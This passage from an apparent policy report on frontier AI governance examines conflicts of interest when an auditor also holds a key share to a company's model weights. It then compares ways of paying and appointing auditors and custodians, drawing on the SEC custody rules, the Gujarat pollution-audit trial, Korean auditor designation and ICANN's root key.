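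A different payer could remove the self-interest that fees create. Suppose a foundation pays the auditor for ten years and the company cannot end the contract. In March, the auditor's staff use their key share to authorize copying the model because they accept a document as the board's approval. In September, the auditor reviews the company's custody arrangements and must decide whether that document was good enough. It would lose no fees by admitting a mistake, but its staff have already judged the document once and will probably find their own reasons persuasive. IESBA's list of common biases includes giving more weight to information that supports an existing belief and overestimating the accuracy of one's own judgments.

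Self-review can also make an auditor too harsh. A firm that refused a request in March might look in September for faults that would justify the refusal.

The two threats often occur together. A firm's reputation could count as an "other interest", so a firm that has made an embarrassing mistake has a reason to hide it and also tends not to see it.

### The SEC's tests and the hosting rule

When the SEC (2021) judges whether an auditor is independent, it looks first at whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

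- creates "a mutual or conflicting interest" between the auditor and the client
- puts the auditor in the position of "auditing his or her own work"
- leads to the auditor "acting as management or an employee" of the client
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client

Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, stressed that how these tests apply may depend on the facts of each case. These tests bind the accountants of public companies, and most AI auditors are not accountants, but they are useful for assessing any auditor.

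American accountants also have a specific rule on looking after a client's data. The *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) defines an auditor as providing "hosting services" if it accepts responsibility for acting as the sole host of a client's information system, holding records that the client can get only from the auditor, or providing "electronic security or back-up services" for the client's data. An auditor that does any of these is no longer independent, and no safeguard can restore its independence. AICPA reasons that the auditor has taken over part of the client's internal control, which is management's job.

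Model weights are data and a key share is part of their electronic security, so an accounting firm that held a share for an audit client would probably break this rule. Journal of Accountancy's *Comply with the newly effective ‘Hosting Services’ interpretation* (2019) suggests asking whether the client could change providers without relying on data that the auditor holds. If it could not, the auditor is probably hosting. A key share might pass this test if only three of five shares are needed, because the other custodians could issue a replacement without the auditor's help. It would fail if the company needed all five.

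Passing would not settle whether the auditor is independent, since providing electronic security is enough by itself to impair independence. According to Journal of Accountancy's *How data-hosting services affect independence* (2017), the pivotal question is whether the auditor has accepted responsibility for custody or control of the information. For example, an auditor may keep a copy of a client's payroll data to support its own work but may not store the client's original leases. A custodian of model weights accepts that kind of responsibility by signing the custody agreement.

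The AICPA separately lists activities that make an auditor part of management. They include having custody of a client's assets, acting as its stock transfer or escrow agent, and authorising transactions on its behalf or "having the authority to do so". Under that wording, an auditor could lose its independence without using its key share.

### Five conflicts for an AI auditor with a key share

An audit of a company's security should cover the custodians too. The auditor would check whether they store their shares safely, confirm approvals with the directors and keep complete records. If the auditor is one of the five custodians, it has to check its own storage and records. It could leave itself out of the report, but then nobody would check its share.

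A different conflict arises when the auditor has certified a model as safe and must later decide whether to release it. Suppose the custody agreement requires custodians to judge whether a release is safe, as well as check that the board has approved it. The auditor certifies the model's safeguards in March, and in June the company asks to copy the model to a partner's data centre. If researchers have found a way around the safeguards in the meantime, refusing the request would cast doubt on the auditor's own certificate.

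An auditor's key adds little protection against the auditor's own errors. Suppose an auditor wrongly certifies 20% of dangerous models, and each custodian that makes a fresh judgment wrongly approves 20% of requests to release one. With five fresh custodians and a threshold of three, a dangerous model gets both a certificate and a release about 1.2% of the time. If the auditor is one of the five and always stands by its certificate, the figure rises to 3.6%. The problem largely disappears if the custodians only check whether the board has approved the request, because the auditor's opinion of the model is then irrelevant.

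The auditor may also have to report its own mistaken approval. Suppose the chief executive sent a forged board resolution and the auditor's custody staff accepted it. An honest auditor would disclose the mistake in its report, giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the firm. The conflict also weakens the deterrent in the refusal condition. If a separate auditor raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the loss needed to deter the custodian would fall from about $60m to about $12m. A custodian that audits itself can keep the chance at 10% by staying silent.

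Approving access also draws the auditor into management. The company cannot copy the weights unless enough custodians agree, so those who agree take part in the decision. If the copy later causes harm, the auditor will be reporting on a decision it helped make. Refusing access is easier to defend as restraining management, particularly if the custodian owes its duty to an outside body.

The last conflict is that a firm paid as both auditor and custodian has more to lose from a critical audit report. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $0.5m a year from the audit and expects to keep the work for ten years. That profit has a present value of $3.4m, and adding $1.5m a year from custody raises it to $13.4m. If a critical report carries a 60% chance of losing all the work, its expected cost to the firm rises from about $2m to about $8m. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem at Enron, which paid it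 for consulting as well as audits.

When one firm is both auditor and custodian, the chief executive also has new ways to remove it from either role. Under the AICPA's code, a material lawsuit between an auditor and its client's management, or even the threat of one, may impair the auditor's independence. If she sued a small firm for $50m over a refused key request, it might have to resign as auditor. She could therefore get rid of a critical auditor by suing it as a custodian. She could also use a change of auditors at the end of a contract as a respectable reason to replace a custodian.

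The SEC's advocacy test matters less here because holding a key does not normally require an auditor to argue for its client. The test could become relevant if a regulator questioned the custody arrangements and the auditor defended them on the client's behalf.

### Separate teams in the same firm

A firm could assign the audit and the key share to different people who do not discuss their work. The table compares what that would achieve with the effect of having someone other than the AI company pay for both jobs. The comparison is this report's own judgment.

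| Conflict | Closest SEC test | With separate teams | With a different payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking custody controls it helps to run | Auditing its own work | Weaker, but remains | Remains |
| Deciding whether to release a model it certified | Auditing its own work | Weaker, but remains | Remains |
| Reporting its own mistaken approval | Conflicting interest | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |
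| Approving access to the weights | Acting as management | Remains | Remains |
| Losing custody fees because of a critical audit | Mutual interest | Remains | Disappears |

Separate teams help most against unintentional bias. An auditor who took no part in the March approval has no personal decision to defend, much like a new audit partner. But the auditor still has to contradict colleagues, and the firm would pay for a lawsuit or lose the contract. This is why the ethics codes treat the firm as a single unit. IESBA's definition of self-review covers work by anyone in the firm, and AICPA's rules on other services apply to the firm as well as the individual accountant.

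### Madoff and the custody rule

Finance has long experience of the damage that can follow when the people who manage money also hold it. Bernard Madoff's New York firm managed clients' investments and claimed to hold their shares, so the account statements came from the same firm that was stealing the money. By late 2008, the statements showed about $65bn, almost none of which existed. David Friehling, who signed the audits, was the only active accountant at a tiny suburban firm, and he and his family had money invested with Madoff. He pleaded guilty in 2009 and admitted that he had not audited Madoff's firm properly.

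An outside check could have exposed the fraud, because a central depository keeps records of the shares that American brokers hold. Madoff later told the SEC's inspector general that he gave investigators his depository account number in 2006 and expected them to catch him within days, but nobody checked it.

The Madoff case is evidence that an auditor has to compare a custodian's records with something the custodian does not control. It is not a direct precedent for an auditor with a key, because Madoff's auditor did not hold the assets. An auditor that holds a key share would produce some of the records it is supposed to test.

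In May 2009 the SEC (2009) proposed stricter rules for investment advisers who have custody of clients' money or securities. The final rules (SEC 2010), published the following January, require most of these advisers to have an independent accountant verify the assets in an annual surprise examination. The custodian must also send account statements directly to clients, who can compare them with what the adviser tells them. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day (Kreischer Miller, *Surprise Examinations and Other Key Aspects of the New SEC Custody Rules*).

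If the adviser or a related company holds the assets, an outside accountant must also report on the controls that protect them. The SEC thought a surprise examination would not be enough, because the examiner would rely partly on the adviser's or related company's records. The accountant who writes the control report must therefore verify that those records match those of an unrelated custodian, such as the depository. The PCAOB must also regularly inspect the accountant's firm. The SEC's *Supporting Statement* (2025) describes both the surprise examination and the control report as current requirements.

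The SEC considered requiring every adviser to use an unrelated custodian, but feared that small investors would lose popular accounts that combine advice with brokerage. Instead, it recommended outside custody as the best practice.

It also allowed an exception that bears on the question of separate teams. An adviser can avoid the surprise examination if the related company that holds the assets is "operationally independent", which requires four conditions:

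- The adviser's creditors have no claim on the clients' assets.
- The adviser's staff cannot reach or control the assets.
- The adviser's staff and the people with access to the assets have no common supervisor.
- The adviser's staff hold no position at the related company and do not share its premises.

The SEC reasoned that stealing from clients would then take collusion between employees of the two companies, much as it would between unrelated companies. That argument is good for theft but weaker for an audit, because an auditor needs no accomplice to go easy on a sister company. Both have the same owner, and a damaging report would cost that owner money. Even for theft, the SEC thought a custodian under common ownership might be riskier than an unrelated one, and it kept the requirement for an outside control report.

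A similar examination could work for custodians of model weights. An accountant or security firm with no key share would arrive unannounced and ask each custodian to use its share to answer a random mathematical challenge. The answer can prove that the share works without revealing it. The examiner would then compare the custodian's list of approvals with the logs of the machines that store the weights, and ask the directors which requests they had approved. This would find a lost share or an unrecorded approval, but it would be less useful against secret copying, which leaves the original weights in place.

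### Recommending a remedy and then judging it

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a milder kind of self-review, in which the auditor holds no key. When an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, its report would have to recommend corrective actions. Under section 5(g), the developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do in response. Within another seven days, the IVO would have to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the government.

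This is partly ordinary auditing, since the AICPA treats recommendations about a client's internal controls as a normal part of an audit, provided the client decides which ones to adopt. The developer would decide here too, and the IVO would be judging the developer's response as well as its own advice. A new IVO could hardly learn enough about the developer's systems in seven days to give a reliable opinion.

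The danger is greater when the IVO's original diagnosis was wrong. Suppose it finds that users can trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, and recommends a particular filter. The developer installs the filter, but the real weakness is in the model's training. The IVO is then likely to approve the response, because the developer did everything it asked. The risk would be lower if the IVO had recommended a result, such as blocking 99% of a set of test attacks, and let the developer choose the method.

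The licensing rules could make the IVO more reluctant to admit the mistake. If a model it verified proves unsafe, it can defend its licence by showing that it recommended an adequate remedy and the developer failed to carry it out. Withdrawing its advice about the filter would be evidence that the remedy was inadequate.

However, keeping quiet is also risky, because an IVO can lose its licence for failing to report that its earlier recommendations are no longer adequate. This safeguard is weak because the IVO itself decides whether they are adequate, so an IVO that has convinced itself the filter works has nothing to report.

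Section 5(g) is therefore a moderate flaw, much less serious than giving the IVO a key. The government sees the original report and can order an extra assessment of how well the corrective actions are working, but the bill does not require that a different IVO do it. Requiring a different IVO after the most serious findings, and giving it several weeks to do the work, would remove most of the problem without duplicating every routine opinion.

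### Whether an auditor should ever hold a key

There are reasonable arguments for letting an auditor also hold a key. If the chief executive invents an urgent deal to obtain a key share, an auditor with staff inside the company might notice, while an ordinary custodian has only her word for it. Few organisations understand frontier models, and each additional outsider is another possible source of leaks. An auditor with a key share can also withhold it, which the company cannot ignore as it could an audit report.

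The last argument is weaker than it looks, because an auditor holding one share out of five can't block a release alone. Even if the auditor knows a request is improper and refuses it, the chief executive can still get her copy when three of the other four custodians approve. If each is 20% likely to do so, the chance of a wrongful release is 2.7%, compared with 5.8% for five ordinary custodians.

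The auditor could reduce the risk more by warning the custodians than by holding a share. If it held no share but its warning cut each custodian's chance of wrongly approving from 20% to 10%, the risk would fall to 0.9%. Even a warning that cut each custodian's chance only to 15% would be about as effective as holding a share. An auditor that did both could lower the risk to about 0.4%, but the company would lose an auditor that could check the custodians independently, for a small further gain.

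The audit contract would have to let the auditor send such warnings without the company's permission. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared, and a similar clause could stop a warning from reaching the custodians. If the custody agreement let a warning automatically block a request, the auditor would have a veto stronger than any single key share, and most of the conflicts would return. A better rule would pause the request for a few days so that the custodians could question both the auditor and the company before deciding whether to approve it.

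Custodians with little technical knowledge might still follow the auditor every time, so one mistaken audit could mislead all five. They might also assume a request is safe if the auditor gives no warning. The agreement can reduce this second risk by requiring them to always check for the board's approval, even when the auditor has raised no objection.

The shortage of experts is a stronger argument for sharing auditors' knowledge than for giving them keys. A custodian that mainly confirms the board's approval needs secure storage, prompt staff and its own lawyer, which a bank or law firm could provide without knowing how to test a model. Giving custody to auditors would take up the time of experts who are already scarce. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are, how much work they can take on and how independent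 they are from the AI industry, which would help show how severe the shortage is.

If a company still needed a custodian with an auditor's expertise, it could ask a firm that audits a competitor but not the company itself. That firm would understand the technology and have no certificate of its own to defend. It would have to agree not to bid for the company's audit while it held the share and for some years afterwards, because the hope of winning that work would give it a new reason to please the chief executive.

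## Ways to pay and appoint that take control from the company

Even if one outsider does the audit and another holds the key, the company still controls both contracts. Someone else could select the outsider, set the fee, decide whether to renew the contract, or dismiss the outsider instead of the company. Governments and companies have tried several such arrangements and proposed others. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

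### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate, but the factories chose and paid their auditors.

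Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old rules, and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories had to use them.
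- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

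Under the old rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limit, but when the engineering colleges measured the same factories, only 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones.

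The new system reduced that gap from 29 percentage points to about five, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them.

About six months after the last audits, the factories' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

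Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This happened because the regulator was far more likely to penalise extreme pollution. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed factories' behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest audit of an AI company may achieve little if nobody can penalise the company for what the audit reveals.

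### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each separately. They also expected some of them to fail on their own. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some checking. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees could not afford to do the job.

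The bonuses began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. When they began, pollution reported under the new system immediately rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

In terms of the refusal condition, assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could lose by telling the truth, and repeat measurements raised the chance of catching a lie. If an auditor falsified the results of ten visits, each with a 20% chance of being measured again, there would be an 89% chance of at least one repeat measurement.

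A second team could similarly repeat a fifth of an AI auditor's tests. This would be easier than remeasuring a factory's emissions, which change from day to day, because the team can test the identical version of the model.

Custodians handle too few improper requests for ordinary re-checks to reveal much. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that would suit custodians better, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the person under supervision reports it. An independent body could send custodians fake requests with missing or forged board approvals. A custodian who wrongly approves 20% of such requests would have only a 1% chance of refusing all twenty in a set of twenty fakes, compared with 36% for one who wrongly approves 5%. The tests would have to include proper requests too, or a custodian could get a perfect score by refusing everything. They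 would also need a safeguard so that approving a fake could never unlock the model.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat made random assignment permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to factories so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. The factories pay the auditors again, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* confirms that the fee is set in advance. A company can therefore pay for an audit without controlling the auditor's income.

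### Auditors chosen by the South Korean regulator

South Korea has much longer experience of choosing auditors for companies. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, explain that the accountants' professional body assigned all auditors until 1984. Critics thought audits were poor because this gave auditors no incentive to improve. The country then let companies choose their own auditors, and critics blamed poor audits on competition between auditors.

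Since 1991 the regulator has chosen auditors for some companies that seem likely to pressure their auditors, such as those that have broken securities laws. In the system Bae and colleagues studied, the regulator ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by their assets, then matched them in order. A company could not predict which auditor it would get.

Bae and colleagues used data from 1993 to 2008 to compare these companies with others, and with themselves in years when they chose their own auditors. They found no consistent improvement in audit quality. The appointed auditors worked fewer hours and accepted larger unexplained amounts in reported profits.

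One possible reason is that most appointments lasted only a year or two. The company could then choose its own auditor, and about half kept the appointed one, so an appointed auditor still had a reason to please the company. However, the results were similar for companies that stayed under the system for more than three years, when the regulator had to replace the auditor anyway. That weakens the explanation, unless the auditors did not expect their client to stay under the system that long.

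The regulator chose troubled companies, so this test was less reliable than Gujarat's random assignment. Kim and Yi had earlier found that appointed auditors were stricter. Bae and colleagues reproduced that result, but it changed when they included the same companies' other years in the comparison. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) also suggests that appointment may help when a company is trying to manipulate its profits.

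A broader rule took effect around 2020. A company covered by the rule chooses its own auditor for six years, then must accept the regulator's choice for three. Early studies report mixed results. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, associate the rule with better financial reporting. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the rule's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average but improved where the previous auditor had served for at least six years. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* found that audit quality declined after the appointments ended.

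South Korea's auditor designation system took away companies' choice of auditor but did not set the fee. Average audit fees for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Companies complained that they had to pay whatever the appointed firms demanded. New minimum audit hours also raised costs, so appointment does not account for the whole increase. But a company that cannot go elsewhere has little bargaining power, so an outside body that selects an auditor or custodian should also set the fee.

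The Korean regulator decided in 2023 to keep its auditor designation rule despite pressure from businesses, Asia Business Daily reported. It has since relaxed it somewhat. Asia Business Daily's *"Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance* (2025) describes a three-year postponement for companies that oversee their audits well. In 2026 the regulator also proposed letting good medium-sized firms audit large companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality*. This would help with a problem that AI companies will face too, which is that a regulator has little choice of auditor if only three or four firms qualify.

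### The ratings board that Congress considered

In May 2010 the U.S. Senate voted to stop banks from choosing which agency first rated their mortgage securities and similar products. Under the plan, proposed by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker, a board supervised by the SEC would have assigned a rating agency to each new security. Investors would have held most of the board's seats. In his Senate speech *Credit Rating Agencies*, Franken (2013) explained that the board would first consider an agency's capacity and expertise and later its record. Accurate agencies would then get more work, which would answer the old Korean complaint that assigned auditors had no reason to improve.

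The Senate approved the plan by 64 votes to 35. According to Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, Representative Barney Frank removed it during negotiations between the Senate and the House of Representatives because he thought there were too many questions about its consequences. Congress instead told the SEC to study the matter. Under the compromise in the U.S. Code (2010), if the SEC made a rule on assigning ratings, it had to adopt the Senate's system unless it found a better one.

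GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) identified seven alternative ways to pay the agencies, none of which had been put into practice. Among the people who wrote to the SEC, slightly more opposed all the alternatives than supported the Senate's plan. Opponents worried about cost and about replacing one set of conflicts with another. At a public meeting in May 2013, an S&P representative argued that government assignment of rating agencies could create uncertainty and slow the markets.

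The SEC's staff found a more specific weakness. A bank could accept the assigned rating and then pay another agency for a better one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) explains. The SEC decided not to make a rule. That decision doesn't show that the board would have failed, since nobody tried it, but the plan didn't address banks buying a second rating.

An AI company could do the same with audits by publishing a flattering report from its own auditor beside a critical one from an assigned auditor. But hiring a sixth custodian would have no effect if the lock accepts only the five appointed custodians' shares.

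Dyess discusses two milder proposals that would have left banks in control. One would have stopped an agency from rating two deals in a row for the same bank, but the agency could still hope for the deal after next. The other would have taken part of the largest agencies' revenue and returned it as a bonus for accuracy. Dyess objects that an agency could ignore the bonus and earn more by pleasing the banks. This supports Duflo and colleagues' view that bonuses work better when the client cannot choose who evaluates it.

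### Levies and pooled funds

The United States funds the inspection of auditors through a compulsory levy. Listed companies provide most of the budget of the inspector, the PCAOB, through an annual fee based on their market value. A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold the fee, because its auditor may not approve its accounts while the payment is overdue. However, each company still pays its own auditor, and the SEC controls the PCAOB's budget, which it recently cut.

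Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, would extend pooled funding to auditors. AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would each pay about $10m to $50m. By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $10m would pay for at least sixteen basic audits or a few of the more demanding ones.

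An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set qualifications for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and rotate those who worked with a single company. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund by bringing companies together and providing the initial money.

A voluntary fund would be quick to arrange, but companies could leave it. If contributions were $50m, $30m, $10m and $10m, the largest company could halve the fund's income by withdrawing. It would no longer control its own auditor, but the threat of leaving would give it influence over the organisation that pays every company's auditors. A legal duty to contribute would solve this, and a reserve worth two years of spending would help until such a law existed.

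A pooled fund could also pay custodians, whose work is cheaper than a continuous audit. But it should not appoint the same five custodians for every company, because one successful trick or flawed piece of legal advice could then affect the custody of every leading model.

### Meta's Oversight Board and prepaid trusts

A company can also give up control of the money by paying it into a trust. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this for the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who rule on disputed decisions to keep or remove posts. In 2019 Meta committed $130m to the trust, and it cannot take the money back. The trustees can remove a board member for misconduct but not for decisions about content.

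In its first five decisions, published in January 2021, Meta's Oversight Board overruled the company four times. This is encouraging, but Meta lost very little by restoring a few posts. A body funded in advance would face a harder test if its refusal delayed an AI company's most valuable product.

Meta expected its original $130m for the Oversight Board to last about six years. In 2022, less than three years after that first commitment, it added $150m. No other organisation had a duty to provide more, so the board's long-term future still depended on the company it judged. Members whose current salaries are safe may still worry about whether the board will exist in five years.

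An AI company could reduce this dependence by paying more into the trust at the start. If each custodian costs $2m a year and the trust earns 4% after inflation, funding five custodians for ten years would take about $81m. A fund of $250m could pay them indefinitely. It would be cheaper to use a binding formula that required the company to refill the trust whenever it held less than five years' spending, and to let an outside body enforce the payment.

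A company that pays in advance can still choose sympathetic people. Meta picked the four co-chairs of its Oversight Board and then chose the other first members jointly with them, although the board gained more control over later appointments. If an AI company put $250m in trust for five custodians who were friends of its chief executive, the money would protect people who weren't independent of the company.

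### Volunteers and the internet's root key

Some custodians already work unpaid. The internet's domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, guards a root key whose signatures help computers check that the addresses they receive are genuine. At each of two sites in the United States, seven volunteers each hold a metal key to a safe-deposit box containing a smartcard. Any three of the seven cards can activate the device that stores the root key. Another seven volunteers each hold part of a key to the backup, and five parts are needed to use it.

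ICANN chooses the volunteers but doesn't pay them a retainer. When the system began in 2010, they also had to pay for their own travel to the ceremonies where ICANN uses the key. In 2014, ICANN consulted the public on the volunteers' role, including whether it should pay for their travel, and later began offering to reimburse them.

Reimbursing volunteers' expenses creates little dependence, because a volunteer who loses the role also stops having to travel. Refusing to reimburse them can look more independent, but it limits the role to people with money or a generous employer, and that employer may have its own interests. The organisation could still delay or refuse a difficult volunteer's travel money to keep that person away. To prevent this for custodians of model weights, an independent fund could pay the expenses instead.

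In April 2020, the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so several sent their metal keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while the volunteers watched online. The staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to travel again soon. ICANN did this openly and for a good reason, but for a time its staff, like Sky Mavis at Ronin, had enough keys to act alone.

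Unpaid custody would be harder to sustain for model weights than for ICANN's root key. ICANN can schedule its ceremonies months ahead, but an AI company may want an answer from a custodian within days. ICANN also has little to gain by misusing the key, and its volunteers do not normally face a $50m lawsuit for refusing to take part. An unpaid custodian of model weights would need the same legal fund and protection from replacement as a paid one.

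Pay can encourage honesty if somebody other than the company can take it away. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. If an independent body would dismiss a custodian for a wrongful approval, the custodian's $10.1m of future profit is a reason to refuse, one that an unpaid volunteer would not have. With a 50% chance of discovery, a wrongful approval would cost the custodian about $5m of that profit on average.

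### Insurers

Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which the insurer would assess the developer's safety or hire a specialist to do it. He compares this with American car insurers, which fund crash-prevention ratings because they pay for accidents. The developer would still choose its insurer and could leave at renewal, but an insurer that won business by ignoring risks would lose money on claims.

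Insurers can reassess a client throughout the year, and Weil would have them do so whenever a developer started a major training run or released a model's weights. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but it would not itself need to judge each model.

Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has only $5bn to lose. The expected damage is $10bn a year, but the insurer's expected loss is $50m, so a premium based on that loss would reflect only 0.5% of the expected damage. Weil writes that for such risks the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore keep public oversight of these risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones.

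Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more optimistic about catastrophes. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company but did the research before joining it. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one for every 20,000. This example shows that insurers can estimate a rare risk well when they take it on knowingly. But even an insurer with a perfect estimate cannot pay more than it has, so the example does not solve Weil's problem.

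Trout also expects ordinary insurers to exclude AI catastrophes from their policies. The richest developers might then insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would be no real check on their owners. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI companies would own together. No single company could control it, and each would have a reason to stop the others from taking risks. The members could still share an interest in lenient standards, especially if there were only four or five.

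An insurer may also want to keep bad news private. Trout reports that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An auditor who answers to an insurer would need the right to publish its findings or send them to a regulator.

Insurance is much less suitable for paying custodians than for paying auditors. An audit can reduce frequent, measurable losses, such as data breaches, and the insurer can adjust the premium each year. A custodian's most important decision may come only once, and the resulting harm could be too large to insure. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm the client causes deliberately, so the insurer might owe nothing if the chief executive used an unrestricted copy of the company's AI model to seize power.

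The insurer could prefer a quick approval if its policy covered the company's losses from a delayed launch. A refusal might then cost it money at once, while a wrongful release might never lead to a claim. Insurers can support custody better by making it a condition of cover and asking to be told when the company changes the custodians.

### Governments and donors

A government can take all four powers from an AI company. It can choose an auditor, pay the auditor from taxes and grant a legal right of access. But the auditor then depends on officials who may want investment from AI companies or military use of their models. Funding can also change after an election, and a public body can lose its leaders, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) did.

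This dependence is usually less dangerous in an audit than in custody. Journalists, legislators and other experts can challenge a report that favours the government if they can see it. Custodians may have to decide in secret, and a head of government could want an unrestricted model for the same reasons as a chief executive. If one state pays and can dismiss three of the five custodians, it may be able to get all the approvals it needs.

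Spreading the funding among several payers reduces the risk. Suppose a release needs approval from three of five custodians. If a payer can always win over the custodians it funds, and each of the others independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving, the chance of a wrongful release is 100% when the payer funds three custodians, 49% when it funds two, and 18% when it funds one. The payers must also be independent of one another. Five ministries in the same government would count as one payer if the head of government could dismiss all five ministers.

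Donors can fund auditors without having any power to compel a company, but their money may come from the AI industry. A donor who gives an auditor $5m and owns $200m of shares in the company being audited would lose $6m, more than the grant, if a critical report lowered the share price by 3%. A donor with shares in a rival company would have the opposite interest. Some early investors in AI companies care a great deal about safety, so shareholdings alone do not show which result a donor wants.

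The auditor can limit a donor's influence by taking irrevocable multi-year grants, disclosing the donor's holdings and refusing to rely on any one person for much of its budget. None of this protects the auditor's access to the company's models, and METR has the same weakness.

Donors might be more useful for paying one or two custodians, since a custodian who holds a key share can refuse without further help from the company. The grant would have to cover the whole term from the start. Otherwise a fall in the price of the donor's stocks could leave a custodian without money in the middle of a dispute.

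### The arrangements compared

The last two columns of the table are judgements, because nobody has tried any of these arrangements with custodians of model weights.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who sets the fee | Who renews | Who dismisses | For auditors | For custodians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | A lottery | The organisers | A yearly lottery | The regulator | Strongest evidence, but needs re-checks | Could fill seats from a vetted list |
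| Korean appointment | The regulator | The auditor and company | The regulator, then the company | The regulator | Mixed results | Weak if the company later regains its choice |
| Proposed ratings board | The board | Rules under the SEC | The board | The board | Untested, and companies could buy a second opinion | Promising with long appointments |
| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | The fund | The fund | The fund | Good if companies must contribute | Good with reserves and different custodians for each company |
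| Prepaid trust | The company at first | The trustees | The trustees, while money lasts | The trustees, for misconduct | Protects income but not access | Strong if outsiders select the custodians |
| Unpaid keyholders | The key's owner | No fee | The key's owner | The key's owner | Too much work for volunteers | Needs legal funding and secure seats |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, whom the company chooses | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer | Good for ordinary harms, weak for extreme ones | Poor as the main payer |
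| Government | The state | The state | The state | The state | Good if the findings are public | Dangerous if one state pays three of five |
| Donors | The company, by giving access | The donor | The donor and the company | The company, by ending access | Independent income but insecure access | Useful for one or two seats |
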